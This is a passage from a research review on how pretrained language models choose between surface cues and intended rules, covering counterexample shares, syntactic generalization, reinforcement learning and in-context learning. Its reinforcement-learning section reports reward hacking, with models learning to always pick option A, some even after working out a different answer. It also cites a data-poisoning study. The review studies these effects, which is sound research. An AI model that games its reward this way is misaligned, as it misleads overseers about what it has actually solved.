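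They studied five shortcuts. Three come from SQuAD 1.1, a dataset where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage, and two come from RACE, a set of four-option reading-comprehension exam questions. For each shortcut, they fine-tuned BERT on training sets with 0% to 100% counterexamples, meaning questions that the shortcut does not solve. The sets had 5,000 questions for SQuAD and 4,000 for RACE, and each result is an average over five runs.

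They then looked for the share at which BERT scored equally well on questions the shortcut solves and questions it does not. The table compares this share with BERT's MDL for questions where only the given shortcut works.

| Dataset | Shortcut | MDL (thousands of bits) | Share of counterexamples at which scores were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Look in the first sentence | 4.65 | 70% |
| SQuAD | Look in the sentence that shares the longest phrase with the question | 4.94 | scores unequal at almost every share |
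| SQuAD | Pick the only name or number of the right type | 5.75 | scores unequal at almost every share |
| RACE | Pick an option with the word "and" | 0.52 | 80% |
| RACE | Pick the option that shares the most words with the passage and question | 4.16 | 90% |

Within each dataset, the shortcut with the lowest MDL has the lowest share. Shinoda and colleagues correctly describe the earlier finding that more extractable cues need more counterexamples, but they do not discuss why their own result suggests the opposite.

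Most of the conflict comes from different outcome measures. Lovering and colleagues asked when a model stops making mistakes on a task that it can solve perfectly. Shinoda and colleagues asked when two groups of questions have equal scores, which also depends on how hard the questions are. A "who" question is easier when the passage names one person than when it names five, so even a model that ignores the shortcut would score higher on the one-person questions, and no share of counterexamples would remove the gap.

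The invented scores below show how the two measures can rank the same shortcuts differently. Shortcut A is easy to learn, while shortcut B is harder to learn but solves questions that are also easier in general.

| Share of counterexamples | A: score where it works | A: score where it fails | B: score where it works | B: score where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 60 | 86 | 79 |
| 70% | 80 | 80 | 85 | 80 |
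| 90% | 75 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

If success means a score close to 80 on the questions where the shortcut fails, the model needs only 10% counterexamples to overcome B but far more to overcome A, as Lovering and colleagues would predict. If success means equal scores, the model needs 70% counterexamples to overcome A and never overcomes B.

Scores can also be equal because the cue has stopped being informative. If one of four options has a mark that is unrelated to the answer, the mark will be on a wrong option 75% of the time. If a passage has five sentences and the answer is equally likely to be in any of them, it will be outside the first sentence 80% of the time. The shares of 70%, 80% and 90% are all around these values. Above those shares, scores fell on the questions that the shortcut solves, as one would expect if the model was learning the cue in reverse, for example by avoiding the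 first sentence. An easy cue should also be easy to learn in reverse, which could make the two scores meet sooner.

Lovering and colleagues tested counterexample rates of up to 50%. Even at low rates, models often abandoned a surface cue that was still right most of the time.

The evidence for a link with learnability is also limited. It rests on five shortcuts in two datasets, and MDLs are not comparable across the datasets. BERT's MDLs for the first two SQuAD shortcuts are close, at 4.65 ± 0.12 and 4.94 ± 0.24. RoBERTa's are in the opposite order, at 4.22 and 3.73. These MDLs also cover the whole question-answering task on a selected set of questions, so a low value may again mean that the questions are easy. Shinoda and colleagues did not measure how extractable the intended solution is, so their results cannot test a claim about relative extractability.

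Both findings can therefore be true, but the question-answering study does not confirm the earlier one. A fairer test would use the same fine-tuned models and find the share of counterexamples at which their scores on such examples stop improving.

### Counterexamples for larger models

Recent experiments with larger models suggest that even extensively pretrained models sometimes need more than a few counterexamples to override a surface cue. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions in which every option had a mark. In the basic setup, the correct option was marked "(Reward: 5)" and the others "(Reward: 0)". At test time, they moved the high mark to a wrong option and counted how often the model chose it. When the high mark had always been on the correct option in training, the models chose the wrong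 option with the high mark on 97–100% of commonsense questions.

They then put the high mark on a random wrong option in some of the training questions while keeping the labels correct. Each of these questions is a counterexample of both kinds, because a wrong option has the mark and the right option lacks it. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the rate at which the models followed the mark rose steeply as the mark became more reliable. The curve passed its midpoint at a reliability of 0.94 for Gemma, 0.89 for Qwen3 and 0.88 for Llama, which corresponds to 6%, 11% and 12% counterexamples.

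Completing most of the shift took more counterexamples. The middle of the curve, from 10% to 90% of its rise, spanned 14 to 27 percentage points of reliability. These shares are much larger than the 0.1% that RoBERTa-base needed on one MSGS task, even though the newer models had far more pretraining. Relative extractability could explain this. A printed mark is very easy to read, while a word problem takes several steps of arithmetic, and the training answers were only letters. Jia and Wu similarly suggest that the mark may be the simpler rule, but they did not measure how hard either rule is to learn.

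Counterexamples also helped the models answer math problems that had no marks.

| Training problems with the mark on a wrong option | Accuracy without marks, range over the three models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32–41% |
| 2% | 53–61% |
| 5% | 62–71% |
| 10% | 67–81% |
| 50% | 81–87% |

Problems without marks are roughly like target-only examples, since the model has to find the answer without the cue. In Jha and colleagues' study, cue-only examples helped little with such cases. The difference may arise because pretraining gives a model some arithmetic ability that it can keep using, or because these counterexamples also show right answers without the mark.

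The loss of accuracy was much smaller on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Without marks, Qwen3 answered 86% correctly when the mark had always been right in training and 91% when it had been right half the time. Its rate of following a misleading mark fell from 94.6% to 5.3%. Most of the questions have four options, so a mark that is right half the time is still informative, yet the model learned to ignore it. This is another reason not to read Shinoda and colleagues' shares of 70% to 90% as the amount of evidence needed to override a shortcut.

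Instructions were a poor substitute for counterexamples. When the fine-tuned models were told at test time to ignore the marks, Qwen3 still followed them on 97% of questions and Gemma on all of them. Models trained with the instruction in every example followed the marks more than 99% of the time. The marks still always indicated the right answer in that training data, so training never penalized a model for following them. Jia and Wu tested only one wording of the instruction at test time.

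In a realistic dataset, it can be unclear which examples to count when calculating the proportion of counterexamples. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 on about 940,000 examples. About 250 of these correct a false premise in a question about an invention, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" After training, the model also rejected true premises in questions with the same format, such as the premise that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

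Those 250 examples are less than 0.03% of the data, but they seem to have been nearly all the model's evidence about questions in this format. When Murray and colleagues added counterexamples, which are questions of the same form with true premises and correct answers, the trained models rejected fewer true facts and still rejected over 90% of the false ones. Removing some of the 250 examples also helped. The useful figure here is the share of counterexamples among examples that contain the cue, which a developer could change greatly by adding a few hundred questions. The rest of the data still had some influence, since leaving out a larger set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back also lowered the rate of false rejections.

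The training method may also matter. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from judgments of which answers are better. They set the level of spurious correlation in the training data at 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level, and the preference-based methods were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning. Two levels so far apart are not enough to locate a threshold for any of the methods.

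For larger models, it is still unclear whether the number of counterexamples or their share of the training data matters more. In one of Jia and Wu's experiments, only about 61 of 6,000 training questions had marks, all of them correct. Accuracy with a misleading mark was about 50% for Qwen3 and 48% for Gemma, compared with 67% and 82% for separate models trained without marks. A few dozen examples can be enough to create some dependence on a cue. Jia and Wu cite a 2025 data-poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, which found that a nearly constant number of malicious examples was enough across datasets of different sizes. If the same holds for counterexamples, the percentage needed should fall as training sets grow, but Jia and Wu did not test this by varying the size of their mixtures.

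## Do pretrained models prefer sentence structure to word order?

Most of the surface cues so far have been simple properties of the wording, such as the presence of "the". In another group of experiments, the cue is a word's position in the sentence, and the target feature is the word's place in the grammatical structure. Most of these experiments also require the model to write a sentence rather than label one.

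English forms a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "has", to the front of the sentence. The correct rule, *move-main*, moves the auxiliary of the main clause, while *move-first* moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules produce the same question unless a relative clause with its own auxiliary follows the subject.

| Used for | Statement | Question under move-main | Question under move-first |
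|---|---|---|---|
| Training | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| Testing | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |

The example comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that people must have an innate preference for structural rules, because children all learn move-main even though they rarely hear a question that rules out move-first.

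### Networks without pretraining

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (*Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, 2020) trained 100 copies of each of nine recurrent network designs on ambiguous questions. The training data also included statements that the networks only had to copy. Some of these statements had a relative clause after the subject, but the networks never saw the matching questions. The score is the share of test questions that begin with the main clause's auxiliary. Most networks nearly always began with one of the two auxiliaries, so a score near 0 means the network moved the first auxiliary (move-first).

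Eight designs learned the training task. Five of them mostly used move-first, with median scores between 0.01 and 0.17, one was almost evenly split, and two preferred move-main, at 0.64 and 0.78. In a second task, the networks changed verbs from past to present tense. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the structural rule gives "swims" because the subject is "zebra", while a rule based on the nearest noun gives "swim". All eight designs followed the nearest noun, including the two that had preferred move-main, with medians of 0.04 or less.

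Only one network followed the structural rule on both tasks, with scores of 0.99 and 0.94. The researchers supplied it with parse trees, which are diagrams of how words group into phrases, and it combined words in the order the trees gave. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 0.05 and 0.07. Adding brackets around the correct phrases in an ordinary recurrent network's input raised its score on questions to only 0.35. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do may require a network with tree structure built in.

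### BERT as a judge of questions

BERT has no built-in trees, but it was pretrained on a great deal of text. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, fine-tuned 20 copies of its larger version to label questions as acceptable or unacceptable. One training pair was the acceptable "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" and the unacceptable "Is the man who going has seen the cat?" Here the competing rule is that the last auxiliary moves. The test pairs put the relative clause at the end, so the structural rule gives "Has the man seen the cat who is going?" and the last-auxiliary rule gives "Is the man has seen the cat who going?"

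All 20 copies labeled both sentences correctly in more than 99% of test pairs, where guessing would give 25%. BERT might have learned during pretraining which questions are grammatical, so another task used an arbitrary label based on whether the verb inside the relative clause is in the past tense. The median was again above 99%. On a third task, about words like "himself", the median was above 92%, though some copies got only about half the pairs right.

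BERT failed on a fourth task, about where "any" can appear, with a median near 0%. Six copies of BERT consistently grouped the sentences with "any" near the end. They might have been using word order, but "any" was also in the main clause of those sentences, so a structural rule could also explain the grouping.

Even the successes have other possible explanations. "Who going" is an odd word pair in English, so a classifier could reject a question containing it without identifying which auxiliary moved. Warstadt and Bowman controlled for one such shortcut but acknowledge that they could not rule out all of them. They also did not run the tests on a version of BERT without pretraining.

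### Models that write the sentence

Such shortcuts are less useful when the model has to write the question. It has to choose the auxiliary first, and both "Does my unicorn" and "Doesn't my unicorn" could begin a correct question. The output also shows directly which word the model moved.

In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave this test to T5 and BART, pretrained models that turn one text into another, and to their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. They added a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones. The structural rule moves the object to the front, while the word-order rule moves the second noun. Both rules turn "Your quails amused some vulture" into "Some vulture was amused by your quails". But for "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", the structural rule gives "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns",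 and the word-order rule gives "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses".

Each training set had 100,000 examples, about half of which were sentences to copy. The table shows how often the models moved the correct auxiliary or noun on test sentences where the rules give different results.

| Task | LSTM, no pretraining | Transformer, no pretraining | T5 | BART | mT5 | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
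| Questions, English | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Questions, German | 0.33 | 0.05 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Passives, English | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Passives, German | 0.44 | 0.07 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |

BERT, T5 and most later language models are transformers, a type of network. When the networks without pretraining moved the wrong word, they nearly always moved the one that the word-order rule picks. The pretrained models mostly used the structural rule, although mBART's score on English questions varied during fine-tuning, with an average of 0.59 and a maximum above 0.9.

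The pretrained models were also much larger than the other two. To separate size from pretraining, Mueller and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the models on the same tasks for up to 500 passes. These models' best scores on questions were between 0.38 and 0.50, about what picking one of the two auxiliaries at random would give. Size alone does not produce the structural preference, though such large models might need far more training data to learn any stable rule.

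Another possibility is that the pretraining text contained the answer. In a sample of 118 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining data, the researchers found 13 pairs in which a statement with at least two auxiliaries appeared next to its matching question. None of these pairs ruled out move-first, and the researchers estimated that mT5 saw about two that did during pretraining.

This search counted only questions that appear next to the matching statement. But a question like "Will the man who did read the book leave?" shows the structural pattern by itself, and such questions are more common. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this kind in about 0.2% of sentences in a collection of mostly transcribed speech and simple texts. Mueller and colleagues accept that their models' training data probably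 contained sentences with the tested structures. They doubt that the models merely imitated those sentences, because the outputs were often ungrammatical in other ways, such as copying the auxiliary to the front without removing the original.

mT5's errors also suggest that it learned a series of operations on parts of the sentence, rather than a general link between active and passive meanings. After training on question formation only in English, it nearly always moved the correct auxiliary in German too. But German passives need steps that English ones don't, such as moving the main verb to the end. After training on English passives, mT5 applied the English steps to German sentences and produced passives with English word order.

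### Depth and type of text

*How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) examines which properties of a model and its pretraining produce the structural preference. Mueller and Linzen began with versions of T5 that differed in size and shape, each pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding layers improved accuracy much more than widening them. When they fitted a line to accuracy against the number of parameters, with both on the same scale, the slope was 0.70 for models that differed in depth, compared with 0.13 and 0.25 for two measures of width.

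They then pretrained their own small T5-type models on 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models moved the correct auxiliary in questions.

| Layers in each half of the model | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

The eight-layer model needed 5 million words of speech to children to choose the correct auxiliary well over half the time. To do as well, it needed 100 million words of general web text or of Simple Wikipedia, which uses easier language, or 1 billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. RoBERTa needed between 1 billion and 30 billion words to show a fairly consistent linguistic preference on MSGS.

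The advantage of child-directed speech may be smaller than these figures suggest. Mueller and Linzen chose the pretraining length that worked best for child-directed speech, then used it for Wikipedia too. More text did not always help. The eight-layer model scored 0.46 with 10 million words of Wikipedia but only 0.27 with 100 million. Adding the 5 million words of child-directed speech to 100 million words of web text changed the score from 0.67 to 0.60. The amount of text needed also depends on the task. The model trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia moved the correct noun in 98% of passives.

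Yang and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results for models pretrained on small amounts of text. They pretrained transformers on 10 to 100 million words and, without any fine-tuning, tested whether each model gave a correct question a higher probability than one with the wrong auxiliary in front. Guessing would score 50%. Models trained on their child-oriented collection scored 52–56%, and models trained on Wikipedia scored 59–61%. GPT-2, which had far more pretraining, scored 79%, and GPT-5.4, a much newer model, scored over 90%.

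Unlike Mueller and Linzen, Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on 100,000 examples, and only 4 to 9 million words of their collection were speech to children. Mueller and Linzen's finding that 5 million words are enough therefore applies to pretraining followed by fine-tuning on many question pairs, and does not mean that the pretrained model can already form questions.

A preference for structure may also be tied to the words through which a model learned it. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained small models in two stages and tested them on English subject-verb agreement. Some models saw sentences in the first stage showing that verbs agree with the subject rather than the nearest noun, but none saw such sentences in the second. Including these sentences raised accuracy by 5.5 points when both stages were in English, by 1.7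 when the first was in German and by 0.5 when it was in Japanese. When both stages were in English but the second used new codes for every word, the gain was only 0.8 points. But the main part of the network was frozen in the second stage, which limited how far the models could adapt.

### When transformers learn the structural rule from scratch

Later work showed that models can sometimes learn the structural rule without built-in trees or pretraining. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from random weights with five different objectives. Transformers trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question chose the correct auxiliary about 75% of the time on average, and some copies reached 100%. With the other objectives, such as predicting only the question, average accuracy on English questions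 was at most 60% in every setting they tried. A recurrent network also learned the structural rule when trained to predict every word. The 2020 finding that only tree-structured networks generalize this way therefore depended partly on the training objective.

The trained transformers contained both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that scored 30% on the test questions and searched for sets of attention heads (the components that pass information between words) to remove. One reduced network, which followed the move-main rule, scored 100%, and another, which followed the move-first rule, scored 0%. Both still handled the type of question used in training. The move-first network became detectable after about 6,000 training steps and the move-main network after about 9,000. Both remained for most of training, even as the full model moved toward the structural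 rule. When the researchers added 10,000 counterexamples to the 100,000 training examples, they could no longer find a move-first network.

The strongest result on when transformers learn the structural rule concerns the other sentences in the training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the ambiguous questions the same and changed only the statements that the model had to copy. They compared statements with a relative clause at the end, which leaves the main subject next to its verb, to statements with *center embedding*, where the relative clause separates the two, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

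Without center-embedded statements, all 50 copies of the model failed to learn the structural rule. When all the copied statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored that rule. None of these statements showed how to form a question, so they were not counterexamples. They probably helped because word order is a poor guide to which verb goes with which subject in center-embedded sentences, so predicting their words well requires tracking structure, which the model can then use for questions.

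The results also depended on how varied the center-embedded statements were. With fewer than five sentence structures, the models memorized those structures and could not apply the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, their test accuracy swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, they settled on the structural rule. Mixing the two types of statement also made training unstable, and the copies of the model that did settle ended near either 0% or 100% accuracy, a split that averages over copies can hide.

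Qin and colleagues used artificial sentences with a 72-word vocabulary, so their thresholds may not apply to ordinary text. But their result affects how to interpret the earlier experiments, because the fine-tuning data for T5 and BART also included center-embedded statements to copy. Pretraining was therefore not the models' only source of information about structure. The networks without pretraining received the same kinds of statement but mostly followed word order, so pretraining still made a difference.

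### Is the structural rule easier to extract?

None of the studies of BERT, T5 and BART measured how easily the models could learn each rule by itself, so their results show which rule a model prefers but not whether relative extractability explains the preference.

McCoy and colleagues trained ordinary and tree-structured networks, without pretraining, on questions that fit only move-first, and trained others on questions that fit only move-main. Both types reached 100% accuracy on either rule, but they favored opposite rules when the training data fit both. As in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, final accuracy did not predict which rule a network learned from ambiguous data.

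One could test extractability by repeating this with pretrained models and recording the code length for each rule. If Lovering and colleagues are right, move-first should take more bits than move-main in mT5 and fewer in the small networks without pretraining.

Some evidence suggests that the effort a model needs to use sentence structure can vary even when the model already represents it. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) gave T5 only 100 examples of turning active sentences into passives. It wrote 40% of new passives exactly right. With extra training on millions of artificial rearrangements of sentences, it got 58% right, compared with 45% after extra training on parsing alone. Practice at using structure therefore helped more than practice at identifying it. Because the data were not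 ambiguous, the experiment shows that the model learned the task faster, not that it changed which rule it prefers.

Ahuja and colleagues did compare the simplicity of two rules, but outside the network. For a simple agreement task, they wrote grammars that generate the training sentences either from phrase structure or from word order, then calculated how probable each grammar G is given the data D. In bits, this is

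−log₂ P(G | D) = −log₂ P(G) − log₂ P(D | G) + constant

The first term on the right is the code length of the grammar, and the second is the code length of the sentences given that grammar. The more probable grammar gives the shorter total description, so this is a form of MDL. Transformers tended to adopt the structural rule when the phrase-structure grammar was more probable, and they failed to adopt it in a case where the word-order grammar was more probable. This suggests that a structural rule can be simpler for a model that has to predict whole sentences, even if move-first looks simpler for questions alone. But the code lengths are for grammars that the researchers wrote, and a network may find a rule easy or hard to learn for other reasons.

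## Does the pattern hold for reinforcement learning and for learning from prompts?

Developers can also adapt pretrained models without training them on labeled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *in-context learning*, a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model's weights do not change. Rewards and solved examples, like labels, can be consistent with two different rules.

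### A reward that fits two rules

Cruz and colleagues applied Lovering and colleagues' experimental design to reinforcement learning. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews. The model received a high reward for positive text if the prompt had the target feature, and for negative text if it did not. Because GPT-2 tends to write positive text, they started with a copy that had been trained further on film reviews, which made it more neutral.

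In their "score" task, a rating comes before each opening. The target feature is a rating above 6, and the surface cue is the word "review".

| Kind of prompt | Example | Rewarded text | Share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8/10 review: | positive | (1 − p)/2 |
| Neither | 3/10: | negative | (1 − p)/2 |
| Cue-only | 3/10 review: | negative | p |
| Target-only | 8/10: | positive | 0 |

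A separate sentiment classifier M gives a high score to positive text. It reads the prompt x together with the model's continuation y, and the reward is

R(x, y) = M(x + y) if t(x) = 1, and −M(x + y) if t(x) = 0

which Cruz and colleagues rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. When p is zero, a model that writes positive text after "review" earns as much as one that writes it after a high rating. On cue-only test prompts, the model that follows "review" writes positive text and earns a low reward.

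Cruz and colleagues measured the MDL of each feature with five probing runs. The last column of the table shows the share of cue-only prompts at which the model earned a high reward on those prompts.

| Target feature | Surface cue | MDL of the cue | MDL of the target | Relative extractability | Cue-only share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opens with a dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
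| Rating above 6 | Contains "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opens with "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Has a dollar sign (second, if both signs appear) | Has a number sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | none |
| Has a dollar sign (first, if both signs appear) | Has a number sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | none |
| Opens with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | none |

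When training included no counterexamples, the average reward on cue-only and target-only prompts rose with relative extractability, as expected if the supervised result carries over. The first and last tasks use the same two features but swap which is the target and which is the cue. GPT-2 needed no counterexamples when the dash was the target and a great many when it was the cue, as expected if it followed the dash in both tasks.

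This experiment also partly avoids a problem with the supervised one, where measuring the target's MDL involved nearly the same task as the main experiment. Here the MDL comes from a classifier trained on labels, while the outcome comes from a model trained with rewards to write text.

But six tasks is a small sample. Cruz and colleagues designed the count of spaces to be practically impossible to extract, so the first and last tasks test only the extremes. The ratios for the rating and "film" tasks are 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so their order is uncertain.

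### When the model gives up on the target

The 50% figure for the hardest task may not mean that GPT-2 learned to count spaces. At high cue-only shares, its reward on "both" prompts fell sharply, even though the cue and the target agree there. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write negative text after every prompt. Such a model earns a high reward on every cue-only prompt, and it is right 75% of the time when half of the training prompts are cue-only. Jha and colleagues saw a similar shift toward "always negative" in their networks. The evidence that harder targets need more counterexamples therefore comes mostly from comparing the three tasks with ratios above 1 to the two with ratios around 0.6.

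The choice of runs matters here too. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, which they took as a sign that training had not converged. Developers would also discard such a model, and the filter does not use the prompts where the features conflict. But it removes models that always write positive text and keeps those that always write negative text. Cruz and colleagues do not report how many runs they excluded from each task, and they may have excluded more from the hard tasks than from the easy ones.

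The rating task was the only task in which cue-only prompts also improved the reward on target-only prompts, perhaps because both of its features are specific words at fixed positions in the prompt.

To test the hypothesis without the complications of language, Cruz and colleagues trained a small transformer on prompts of ten digits. The transformer had to write five more digits, in increasing order if the target feature was present and in decreasing order if not. The cue was again the presence of a 2, but the targets were much closer in difficulty because the vocabulary was ten digits instead of 50,000 numbers. The targets' ratios were 1.01, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.29. With a cue-only share of 10%, the transformer earned a reward above 0.9 when the target was "contains a 1". It needed a much larger share when the target was "the first and last digits are equal".

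Cruz and colleagues report similar results for the large version of GPT-2 and for a second set of tasks about toxic text. They reused the small model's MDLs for the large one, so that result does not test whether how extractable features are for a model predicts that same model's behavior. Both models are tiny by current standards.

### Rewards in newer models

Later studies used larger models but did not measure extractability. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. They trained models with rewards for correct answers, then tested them on questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% for a copy trained on shuffled options. Llama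 3.1 8B got 31% right, compared with 82% for its copy trained on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

Some models worked out the right answer in writing and then chose A anyway. A language model judge found this in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses, but a stricter check that matched only the final number found it in 19%.

The training procedure favored the shortcut. In its first stage, the models had to answer with a single letter, without writing any steps, which makes arithmetic much harder. "Choose A" is about as easy as a rule can be, since it does not depend on the question. Relative extractability could therefore explain both why models learned the shortcut and why larger Qwen2.5 models resisted it, since the arithmetic is presumably easier for them. But Llama 3.1 8B could also solve most of the problems and still learned to choose A.

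Ease of detection is probably not the only factor. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards on 500 factual questions and 500 math problems, and let it search the web or run Python code. In one run, they added a made-up web-index reference to every factual question and to none of the math problems. When they added this reference to GSM8K problems at test time, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without it. When the factual questions instead carried a cue that suggests programming in training, such as a "CODE" tag, the cue raised the search rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. All of these cues are short strings that should be easy to detect, so the difference probably comes from what they mean.

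They also varied how often another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, appeared with factual questions. On difficult math problems, this cue raised the search rate by 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with it were factual questions, and had no effect at 70%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the location of this threshold is uncertain.

### Which rule does a prompt teach?

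Lovering and colleagues' measure of extractability does not carry over directly to in-context learning, because it requires changing a model's weights, which stay fixed when the model learns from a prompt. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* that extending the concept to in-context learning is not straightforward. They measured only which feature a model prefers.

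They tested the original GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and a version with additional training to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 ambiguous examples. In one case, positive film reviews had the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews the label 0, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for the type of review. The researchers then asked the models to label 1,200 texts on which the two features disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. The table shows how often the answers followed the feature that usually defines the task, averaged over three sets of examples. A score of 50% means no preference.

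| Usual feature | Competing feature | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant review | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |

The preference for sentiment over punctuation more likely comes from familiarity than from ease of detection alone, since the punctuation rule depends on a single character, an exclamation mark or a period. Si and colleagues suggest that a prompt may work partly by leading the model to recognize a task it already knows, and classifying reviews by sentiment is a very common task.

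On entailment, the original GPT-3 tended to follow word overlap, much as BERT did after fine-tuning. But Si and colleagues did not test whether each model could learn each feature from a prompt when no other feature fit the labels. The original model may have followed overlap because it could not judge entailment well enough from 16 examples. Instruction tuning may have helped the second model by exposing it to similar tasks.

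### Changing the preference with a prompt

Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the other feature. They added an instruction, replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", or added an explanation to each example. In a separate test, they replaced eight of the 16 examples with counterexamples that supported the other feature. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned model followed it.

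| Desired feature | Competing feature | No change | Instruction | Label words | Explanations | Eight counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | Sentiment | 8% | 99% | over 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Length | Sentiment | 1% | 19% | 72% | 57% | 24% |
| Final punctuation mark | Sentiment | 1% | about 15% | 3% | about 50% | 2% |
| Genre of the text | Entailment | 34% | 76% | 97% | 84% | 76% |
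| Word overlap | Entailment | 39% | 35% | 36% | 42% | 52% |

The model was easy to switch to another feature that concerns the meaning of the text, but much harder to switch to punctuation or overlap. In the punctuation test, half the examples contradicted the sentiment rule, yet the model still followed sentiment 98% of the time. When Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models, a 50% share of counterexamples was enough for every pair of features, but those models saw far more than eight counterexamples.

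Instructions worked only for the model trained to follow them. Averaged over all tasks, they raised the use of the less usual feature by 24.2 points in the instruction-tuned model and lowered it by 2.4 points in the original model. Label words raised it in both models, by 24.4 and 15.6 points respectively.

Prompts can also fail to change a newer model's preference. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), examples in the prompt barely changed which visual cue models used to answer questions about images. When the examples depended on whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, Gemma-4-12B could usually state the rule. But when it had to answer, it chose the bottom object whichever position the examples supported.

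### Do fine-tuning and prompting produce the same preferences?

If fine-tuning and learning from a prompt favored the same rules, extractability measured by fine-tuning might also predict what a model learns from a prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers used invented languages, in which a grammar generates strings of symbols such as digits. They gave each model the same strings either as fine-tuning data or in a prompt, then measured how well it predicted new strings.

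They defined similarity of inductive bias as the correlation, across test strings, between the losses from fine-tuning and the losses from prompting. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. So with few examples, fine-tuning and prompting make roughly the same strings easy or hard to predict. Some of this agreement may come from the shared pretrained model, which already predicts some strings better than others.

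The choice of symbols affected in-context learning much more than fine-tuning, even when the grammar stayed the same. In-context learning worked worst with symbols the model had rarely seen in pretraining. This fits the idea that familiarity strongly influences what a model learns from a prompt. But Ghosh and colleagues did not measure the extractability of any feature, and their strings did not involve two competing rules, so the correlation does not show whether both methods would lead a model to learn the same rule from ambiguous data.

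Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, asked whether further training can change the preferences that a model shows when it learns from a prompt. They gave Qwen3 models up to 49 pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function and asked for the next output. To infer which functions a model expects, they compared its answers with those of *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that assume a certain degree of smoothness. A Gaussian process predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next output. The log-likelihood of the language model's answer ŷ is then

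log p(ŷ) = −(ŷ − μ)² / (2σ²) − log σ + constant

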